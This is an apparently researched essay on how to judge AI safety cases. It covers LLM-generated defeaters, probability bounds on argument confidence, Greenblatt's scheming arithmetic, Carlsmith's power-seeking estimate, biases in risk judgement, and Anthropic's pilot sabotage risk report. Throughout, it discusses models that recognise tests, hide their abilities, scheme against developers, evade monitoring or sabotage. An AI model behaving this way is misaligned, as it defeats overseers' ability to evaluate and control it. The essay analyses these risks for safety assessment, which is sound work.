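It takes little effort to get many doubts from a language model, and the model has no career at the company to protect. Researchers began testing the idea in earnest in 2024, with models that are now several generations old. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) examined whether a model could work with eliminative argumentation. According to Gohar and colleagues, the paper explored the model's understanding of the notation and concepts but left empirical validation for later.

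Gohar and colleagues then ran such a test with GPT-3.5, using two safety arguments for which people had already listed defeaters. One was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other was about whether a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters. The team gave the model one claim at a time, with no examples or description of the system, and asked it to find all the defeaters. Two researchers independently compared its answers with the human lists.

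In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 altogether. Some of these required knowledge of the system that it had not received, but it also had trouble with defeaters that challenged an implicit assumption. For example, one claim about the collider depended on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, while the model assumed it was.

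When Gohar and colleagues asked the model for more defeaters in the drone case, it produced five reasonable ones that were not on the human list. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging something. The model's example was birds, which attack drones quite often.

These results are less impressive than they appear. Gohar and colleagues measured how many known defeaters the model found, but not how many of its suggestions were useless. They report only that some were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about budget constraints. A model that listed every conceivable problem would do very well on their measure. The study also used the human lists as its standard of comparison, so for the collider it could not reveal doubts that both the analysts and the model had missed.

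*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes practical experience with using language models to generate defeaters, from a study Viger and his colleagues had published the year before. By 2026 researchers had also begun to grade such defeaters automatically, as in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. Current models would probably find many more of the collider's defeaters than GPT-3.5 did. It matters more whether they are better at questioning implicit assumptions, because a human team can miss those for years.

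Using this method on a frontier model raises two further problems. A model that hides its abilities in tests might also leave "the model recognised the test" off its list of doubts, so the developer should at least use a different model to generate them. And because doubts are so easy to generate this way, the count in eliminative argumentation becomes even easier to inflate. A developer could generate 500 in an afternoon, refute 490 easy ones and report the total, when the reviewer needs to read the other ten.

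## How much confidence can each form justify?

A reviewer who has read the ten doubts the developer could not refute must still decide how far to trust the conclusion. Probability theory limits that trust, and the limits are much the same for an argument as for a list of scenarios.

### Adding up doubts

Adams and Levine, who study the role of probability in deductive logic, define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. They cite an elementary theorem that in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

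P(conclusion false) ≤ P(premise 1 false) + … + P(premise n false)

The probability that a valid argument's conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its individual premises are false. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of at least one false premise is never more than that sum.

Ten premises that are each 99% likely to be true leave up to 10% doubt about the conclusion. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, which leaves up to 9.6% doubt. If they can only fail together, for example because all ten depend on the evaluators having tested the right version of the model, the limit falls to 1%. These figures are upper limits because the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false.

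The theorem covers only valid arguments. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability*, someone who has seen 1,000 white swans concludes that all swans are white. This person can be certain of every premise and still be wrong. An inductive step in a safety case also adds doubt, which the sum omits unless the author states the missing condition as a side claim and gives it a probability.

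### Adding up pathways

For a list of scenarios, the limit applies to the risk itself:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm by pathway 1) + … + P(harm by pathway n) + P(harm by an unlisted route)

Suppose a developer lists nine pathways, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to harm, and puts the chance of harm by any other route at 1%. The total is at most 1.9%, and more than half of it comes from the unlisted routes, the estimate with the least evidence behind it. Safeguards that blocked all nine pathways would only lower the limit to 1%. If the developer left out the unlisted routes, the total would be 0.9%, less than half the correct figure.

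An explicit argument built from the same estimates gives the same result. It has nine premises of the form "this pathway does not lead to harm", each 99.9% likely, and a completeness claim that is 99% likely. The doubts again add up to 1.9%. Rewriting a list of pathways as an argument therefore doesn't justify any more confidence, and in either form the total doubt can't fall below the doubt about completeness. A missing completeness claim is easier to notice in an explicit argument, because the argument is visibly invalid without it, while a list of nine pathways looks finished even with no entry for other routes.

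Even the 1% figure is hard to support. If harm by an unlisted route had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 years (0.99³⁰⁰). A developer would therefore need roughly 300 years of experience without such harm to rule out a yearly risk of 1% with the usual 95% confidence. An airline with 300 similar aircraft collects that much experience in a year, but the developer of a new frontier model has nothing comparable and must rely on judgement.

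### When the argument is wrong

The sums above take the argument itself for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the condition that the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

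An expert's report gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Suppose a safety case estimates the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a 5% chance of harm if it does. The corrected risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.05%. This is about 500 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

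The 5% is the weakest number in this calculation because it describes a situation that the safety case doesn't cover. The table shows how much the result depends on it and what a second argument could contribute.

| Invented case, with a claimed risk of one in a million | Chance of a flaw | Chance of harm if flawed | Corrected risk | Multiple of the claimed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 500 |
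| One argument, for a system that is probably harmless anyway | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0011% | 11 |
| Two independent arguments, both of which would have to be flawed | 0.01% | 5% | 0.0006% | 6 |

Flawed arguments are common enough to make the correction worthwhile. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They also discuss the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists had estimated a chance of less than two in a billion per year of operation that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. The physicists' argument took around 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

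The physicists' argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the accelerator had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. As far as anyone can tell, the physicists' conclusion was still right.

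One objection to the correction is that an error could equally mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that a claimed risk of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower. The correction hardly matters for more modest claims. With the same 1% chance that the argument is flawed and 5% risk if it is, a claimed risk of 2% would become 2.03%.

The correction therefore limits how strong a safety claim a single argument can support. If a flaw in the argument would mean a 5% chance of harm, then to meet the limit of one in ten million a year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer has to put the chance of a flaw below two in a million, and nobody can be that sure of an argument about a large language model.

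Independent arguments for the same conclusion can justify more confidence than one argument alone. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would decay quickly. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer could similarly support an inability argument with a control argument, so that harm requires both a capable model and a failure of monitoring. However, the two arguments aren't independent if a model that hides its abilities from evaluators can also hide its actions from the monitor.

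### A fragment with seven parts

Barrett and colleagues reconstructed part of a frontier AI safety case, the claim that a developer needs at most seven days to detect a novel attack and take the model offline, and tried to calculate confidence in it. Following Assurance 2.0, they assign probabilities only after checking the logic, looking for defeaters and dealing with residual doubts. They also distinguish a probability within a claim from confidence in the claim. For example, if a weather forecaster predicts sun all day and adds that such forecasts are right 95% of the time, the 95% is confidence in the claim. This confidence is close to Ord and colleagues' P(A).

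The fragment has seven parts that need a probability. Barrett and colleagues assign invented probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three claims about monitoring, revision and withdrawal, given the evidence. They assign 80%, 90% and 70% to the side claims about that evidence, and 80% to the condition that no time passes between stages. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine these figures. Multiplying them gives 17%. The other way is to add up the doubts, which are the amounts by which each probability falls short of 100%, and subtract the total from 100%. The doubts total 150%, and since confidence can't be negative, the result is zero. This means that the argument guarantees no minimum level of confidence in the claim, not that the claim is false.

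Adding up the doubts is exact when no two of them can be right at once. Barrett and colleagues say it is exact when the doubts are independent, but in that case the exact method is to multiply the confidence in each part. This error matters little at high levels of confidence, where the two methods nearly agree. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, either method requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. With 97% confidence in each part, multiplying gives only 81%. A full case is much larger. If it had 70 independent parts, 99.3% confidence in each would give just 61% for the whole.

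This makes it hard to get a useful number for the claim at the top. Experts would have to judge with more than 99% confidence whether, for example, executives will withdraw a profitable model within a day. Thorough authors also get lower totals, because every extra premise reduces the result, while an author who leaves a premise unstated hides the same doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to raise the result by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues note that such adjustments are subjective. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, researchers asked 19 practitioners how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

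### Asking a panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues propose the Delphi method as a way to get less arbitrary probabilities. Experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points.

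Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters of the cyber template was to be right. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around further training.

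Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, and Barrett and colleagues regard this reproducibility as a major advantage. The advantage is limited because 50 copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, which is a drawback when the developer needs to know whether a premise is 97% or 99.3% likely. Its success on questions that events later settled is weak evidence that it can judge a defeater such as "aggregated scores miss real capabilities", which events may never settle. Newer models would probably forecast better, but these problems would remain. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, with or without help from language models.

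For now, they recommend using the numbers mainly for comparisons, which can be sound even if nobody believes the absolute figures. In the fragment, refuting a doubt about monitoring raises one figure from 60% to 85% and overall confidence from 17% to 25%. Refuting a doubt about the emergency protocol raises overall confidence only to 20%, so the team should probably investigate monitoring first.

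Barrett and colleagues propose showing executives who are deciding on a release a diagram that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement, alongside any numerical estimate of confidence. The evaluator would add a "sentencing statement" explaining why the case is convincing, which doubts they explored and what evidence could disprove it. Barrett and colleagues also call for standard guidelines on assessing confidence. They suspect the most realistic goal is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how carefully the developer has tried to reduce them.

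They also suggest putting the probability into the claim itself, for example "the chance that misuse costs more than $1 billion is at most 2%". The developer then has to argue for the 2%, and can use evidence specific to the system instead of a general rule for combining doubts.

### From 3% to 0.25%

A target like this can be used to calculate how much evidence a developer needs. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, does this for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. He considers AI that outperforms top human experts in nearly all intellectual work, and suggests that a high-assurance safety case might require keeping the existential risk from a company below 0.25% over its lifetime.

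If the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all looked favourable, Greenblatt could imagine lowering his estimate of scheming to about 3%. He thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence will turn out so well. To get from 3% to 0.25%, he says, the developer needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1, meaning that it is 13 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is not. The exact figure is slightly lower:

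- Odds at 3%: 3 to 97, or 0.0309
- Odds at 0.25%: 0.25 to 99.75, or 0.0025
- Required ratio: 0.0309 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 12

The extra evidence could come from a control argument, which relies on measures that would make disaster less likely even if the model were scheming. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 40% chance that a company couldn't reduce the risk tenfold without becoming uncompetitive. A tenfold reduction would still leave a risk of about 0.31%, which is above the target. A fourfold reduction, which he thinks has about a 25% chance of being infeasible, would leave about 0.8%.

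A safety case can also combine several weaker pieces of evidence. Two tests with a ratio of four each give a combined ratio of 16, which is enough, but only if they fail for different reasons. If a scheming model passes both by recognising that it is being tested, the second test adds almost no evidence.

The starting estimate matters as much as the tests. Someone who put the chance of scheming at 0.5% after the same favourable evidence would need a ratio of only about two. Greenblatt acknowledges that estimates of scheming will probably depend heavily on people's prior beliefs, and the arithmetic can't settle that disagreement. He also points out that an 80% chance of a safe outcome is much easier to achieve than an 80% chance of being able to show that the outcome will be safe.

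### Multiplying the stages of a catastrophe

People who argue that AI is dangerous face a related problem with their numbers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The route involves AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

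| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
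| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Breaking the story into stages helps guard against the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. But critics of the method, among them the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, speak of a "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three versions of the worry:

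- People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. If power-seeking systems really were easier to build and tempting to deploy, a disaster on the scale of premise four might be more likely than 65%.
- People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises pushes the total down. Six premises at 90% give 53%, and twelve give 28%.
- The catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false, for instance if someone built such systems out of curiosity without any strong incentive.

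Carlsmith accepts the last point and calls his estimate a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises, though he admits this is unprincipled. To check for the other two biases, he restates the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he was already used to the six-premise version and tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also replies that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. A possible bias in one method doesn't show that guessing the total directly is better.

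The objection about other routes is the strongest, and it explains why the same multiplication is cautious in a safety case but not here. In both, the product is a minimum probability for the conclusion, and it is cautious to underestimate the chance that a system is safe but not the chance of a catastrophe. The remedy is to multiply the probabilities of the stages within each route, add the results for all the routes, and include an estimate for unlisted ones. If three other routes had a 2% chance each and the unlisted ones 1% in total, Carlsmith's 5% would become a total of up to 12%.

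Carlsmith's result is also sensitive to the individual estimates. Raising just the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% more than doubles the product, to nearly 12%. His low and high estimates gave a range from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall figure was now above 10%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that number far too low. He also tries to identify where he and Carlsmith disagree, which would have been much harder if Carlsmith had published only his overall estimate.

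## How do arguments and stories affect the people who judge them?

Carlsmith divided his route to catastrophe into stages partly to guard against the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. Psychologists have studied this and related errors since the 1970s. Their results matter for safety cases because nobody can measure most of the probabilities involved. Reviewers have to judge them, and a document's wording or layout can change their judgement even when the facts stay the same.

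### A detailed event and a broader one

Professionals make this mistake too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. A suspension must be at least as probable as the two events together, because it could happen with or without an invasion. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for both an invasion and a suspension.

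Students made the same error about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. They put its probability at 2.2%, but at 3.1% when the question described a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

A motive can have a similar effect. In another experiment, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he did so to stop the employee from talking to the police, the figure was 50%. Threat models often include a motive, so a critic who gives the attacker a good one may make a scenario more convincing while making it less probable.

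Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The gap between the two groups' estimates shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. Perhaps the story about Poland led its readers to estimate too high. Or perhaps the other group had not thought of Poland and estimated too low, in which case the scenario's readers learned something useful from it.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. One reason is the conjunction fallacy. Another is that people tend to judge an outcome that needs a series of likely steps to be more likely than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a plan for taking a model offline has ten steps, each with an independent 97% chance of going right. A story in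 which all ten succeed sounds almost certain, because every step does, but its probability is only 74%. The plan can fail at any of the ten steps, but each failure is unlikely, so a story about any one of them is unconvincing.

### How much depends on the wording

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) criticised the research programme that produced these results and attributed a list of supposed biases to mental shortcuts. He argued that an answer about a single event, such as a diplomatic crisis in 1983, can't break the rules of probability if, as one long-established view holds, those rules apply only to how often something happens in a series of cases. He also argued that many of the errors largely disappear when people judge frequencies instead.

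Tversky and Kahneman had found the effect of frequencies themselves. They asked students with no training in statistics about a health survey of men in British Columbia. The students estimated how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. Anyone who gives a higher figure for the men who meet both conditions has made an error. Small changes to the question made a large difference:

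| Version of the question | Students | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating the percentage of men over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Other psychologists have argued that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, and that a detailed story often is more plausible. Someone who compares "suspension" with "invasion and suspension" might also take the shorter phrase to mean suspension without an invasion. The blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this second explanation cannot apply to the forecasters, because each group saw only its own question. Tversky and Kahneman add that people made similar errors when choosing between bets, in a question that didn't use the word "probability".

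The critics are probably right that wording explains part of the effect, and developers can apply this when they write questions for reviewers. A developer could ask how many of 100,000 novices who use the model would attack a hospital with its help, and how many would attack anyone, rather than asking how likely each event is. A reviewer who writes down both numbers will probably notice if the number for hospitals is larger. This works less well for an event that could happen only once, such as the loss of control over a particular model, because the reviewer has to imagine a series of similar cases.

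### Imagining an outcome

Picturing an event may lead a reader to expect it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who had imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than students who had imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major post-season game, but imagining a good season had no such effect on their predictions of the team's results during the season.

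Asking some participants to also explain the event they had imagined made no difference. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind. Later experimenters found similar effects when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested.

A scenario may seem more likely to a reviewer after an hour's discussion, even if nobody has produced any evidence for it. As a precaution, reviewers can write down an estimate before reading the scenario and give a reason for any change afterwards. "I had not considered that a suspended user could open a second account" is a good reason.

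News coverage can make some dangers easier to imagine than others. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated the number of deaths from 41 causes. They judged murder to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Their estimates closely followed the number of deaths reported in two newspapers, although the newspapers may have been responding to their readers' interests. Reviewers of AI systems could likewise overestimate the likelihood of a dramatic incident that everyone in the field has discussed, and give less attention to a dull failure, such as a filter that gradually becomes less effective.

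### Missing branches

People's estimates can rise when detail is added and fall when something is left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. The named branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Some participants saw only three of the named branches and the seventh. Their instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

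Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Removing a branch from the diagram does not make its faults rarer, so people who saw a shortened diagram should have counted those faults under "all other problems". The last column of the table shows how large that category would have been if their estimates had matched those of people who saw the full diagram.

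| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would match the full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

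The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average and must all have known that cars have ignition systems, yet they gave the last category only about half of what it should have had. In a follow-up with lay participants, those who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures in general to be less likely. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about a subject adjusted better than people who knew less, but still did not adjust fully.

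Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure which branch a fault belongs to and count a dead starter motor, for example, as a battery problem. Or they may trust the diagram and assume that anything important would be on it. The last explanation seems especially likely with a safety report, because readers know that specialists spent months on it.

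The study compared estimates from each shortened diagram with those of people who saw the full one, not with repair records, so it shows that estimates depend on the diagram but not which estimates are correct. This dependence is still a serious problem for any safety case built on a list. If a list of nine pathways leaves out an important route to harm, an entry for "any other route" will probably not make readers allow enough for it. A tree diagram of claims has the same problem, since the car diagram was also a tree that divided a question into parts.

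### Listing the possibilities

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler explained such results by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In their theory, a person who compares a hypothesis H with an alternative A forms an impression of the evidence for each, called its support and written s. The judged probability is

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

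Dividing a hypothesis into specific possibilities, called unpacking, tends to increase its total support. Unpacking may remind people of a possibility they had forgotten or make them pay more attention to one they already knew.

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer considers whether a model will help a novice cause serious damage. The support is 1 for "damage" and 99 for "no damage", so the judged probability of damage is 1%. If a critic lists three routes to damage and their support adds up to 2.5, the probability rises to about 2.5%. If the developer instead lists the ways in which attacks fail, and this raises the support for "no damage" to 200, the probability falls to about 0.5%. The same reviewer could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of about five without learning anything new about the model.

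Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

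How the possibilities are described can also affect what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with a fever and a headache and said that many diagnoses were possible. When they mentioned only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When they also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did.

A longer list does not always produce a better estimate. In another of the experiments, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. All four were higher than the real frequencies reported in the medical literature. Drawing attention to a specific outcome led the doctors to overestimate its probability.

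Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged a category less probable when the examples listed were atypical of it. A developer who illustrated "misuse by novices" with three far-fetched schemes could therefore make misuse in general seem less likely, perhaps without intending to.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, rather than comparing one specific diagnosis with an unspecified set of alternatives. Many safety reports instead give each named pathway a page and everything else a line. A developer could follow the advice by dividing "any other route" into named groups, such as theft of the model, misuse by staff and combinations of the listed pathways. It could also ask one group of reviewers for the total probability of harm and another for the probability of each pathway.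 If the pathways add up to much more than the total, the reviewers need to find out whether they forgot some routes or were too impressed by the descriptions.

### Evidence in the order of a story

The order of the evidence can matter as much as its amount. In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors reach a verdict, and concluded that they arrange the evidence into a story and choose the verdict that fits it best. In one experiment, students playing jurors heard evidence from a murder trial. Each side's evidence was presented either in the order of the events or witness by witness, as in a real court. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of the events, 78% of the students voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defence's did. When both sides used the same order, about 60% voted to convict.

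The evidence was the same each time, so the presentation caused the difference in verdicts. Presentation could also sway a regulator who compares a safety case with a risk case. A critic can often present the danger as a sequence of events, while the developer's evidence is scattered across test reports, like testimony from separate witnesses. The critic may then have an advantage unrelated to the strength of the evidence. A developer could gain the same advantage with a smooth account of how its safeguards stop an attack. Presenting both sides in the same form would remove this source of bias. In Pennington and Hastie's experiment, verdicts were similar whichever form both sides used.

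### Do explicit arguments help?

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people recognise sound reasoning when somebody writes it out. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked 59 people to choose between bets on two sequences of rolls. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and the other added a green at the end. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, so betting on it is never better, but 63% preferred it.

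A separate group of 88 students considered a similar pair of sequences, along with two arguments. One argument was that the shorter sequence was more probable because it appeared whenever the longer one did. The other was that the longer sequence was more probable because its mix of colours was closer to what one would expect from the die. This time 76% of the students chose the first argument, which is correct.

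This is encouraging for people who favour explicit arguments, but the conditions were favourable. The students saw the right and wrong arguments side by side, whereas the reviewer of a safety case usually sees only the developer's. The problem was also about a game of chance. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar argument much less effective in their best-known problem, which describes an outspoken woman called Linda who cares deeply about social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The description fits a feminist so well that people find it hard to put aside, even when they are shown the logic. A scenario about a scheming AI could be equally hard to put aside.

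Practice in diagramming arguments may improve people's reasoning. Simon Cullen and colleagues (2018) studied undergraduates who took a seminar on argument mapping, where they diagrammed arguments from philosophical texts. By the end of term, they had improved more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. However, the students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those in the seminar also got months of practice and feedback. The study therefore supports training reviewers more than it supports giving diagrams to untrained ones.

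In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined several real safety arguments, from fields including air traffic control, and found logical fallacies in them. They used these to develop a list of common fallacies for authors and reviewers to check for. Professionals had worked on these arguments, so writing an argument out clearly doesn't make it sound, even in expert hands. But a later reader could identify the faulty step and say what was wrong with it.

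Knight later worked with David Rinehart and Jonathan Rowanhill on studies for NASA that examined whether assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases) work. They reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners about the benefits. This is a sensible way to find out what experienced people believe and why, but it can't show how much safer writing a case makes a system. Practitioners who have spent years on such cases also have some motive to believe the effort was worthwhile.

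Reviewers of explicit arguments also have to judge how confident to be in each part, which people do badly. Barrett and colleagues calculated that an argument fragment with seven parts needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people decided which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99% confidence, they were right only 73% of the time. In a second experiment, participants first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, which helped somewhat, but at odds of 50 to 1 or more they were still right only 83% of the time.

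Specialists can be overconfident too. Slovic and colleagues cite a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges included it. Dividing a safety argument into smaller claims lets a reviewer see where it depends on such judgements, but the reviewer still has to make them.

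The participants in these experiments were students, doctors, mechanics, forecasters and other volunteers, and none was reviewing an AI safety case. Barrett and colleagues used a panel of language models to judge doubts about the cyber template, but did not have it compare different forms of the same case.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test how the form of a safety case affects its reviewers. Researchers could write one AI safety case as a diagram, as a prose argument and as a set of scenarios, and hide the same flaws in each. The flaws might include a missing route to harm and an evaluation that the model could have recognised as a test. A different group of reviewers would read each version, and the researchers would count the flaws each group found and the false alarms it raised. They should also include a version with no flaws, since a form that makes reviewers suspicious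 of everything would otherwise look like the best one.

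## Which form have AI developers used so far?

Developers have had to choose a form without the results of any such experiment. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, defining sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by a team of its own employees and one by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) helps show what an outsider could check in the report and what had to be taken on trust.

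### A risk report or a safety case?

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" for any model that passed a certain capability threshold, identifying the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, so the company wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) for practice, and its policy did not depend on the result. The report says Anthropic had never prepared a complete affirmative case before and knew of none from another frontier developer.

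Bowman and colleagues called their document a "risk report" because "safety case" might suggest they were claiming to have met a risk level fixed in advance. They wanted to describe the risk as they found it. The report has no objective in Buhl and colleagues' sense, because Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible" without setting a limit to compare it with. Two readers could therefore accept everything in the report and still disagree about whether the company should have released the model.

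In most other respects, the report resembles a safety case. It has a scope, evidence and a good deal of argument, and Anthropic calls it "this safety case" in one footnote.

### Three general claims

Anthropic begins with three claims about Opus 4 that count against almost every kind of sabotage:

- Reliability: the model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
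- Concealment: on complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- Goals: it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The claims about reliability and concealment support what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, and the claim about goals supports what they call a trustworthiness argument. Anthropic also makes a control argument by describing how it monitors the model.

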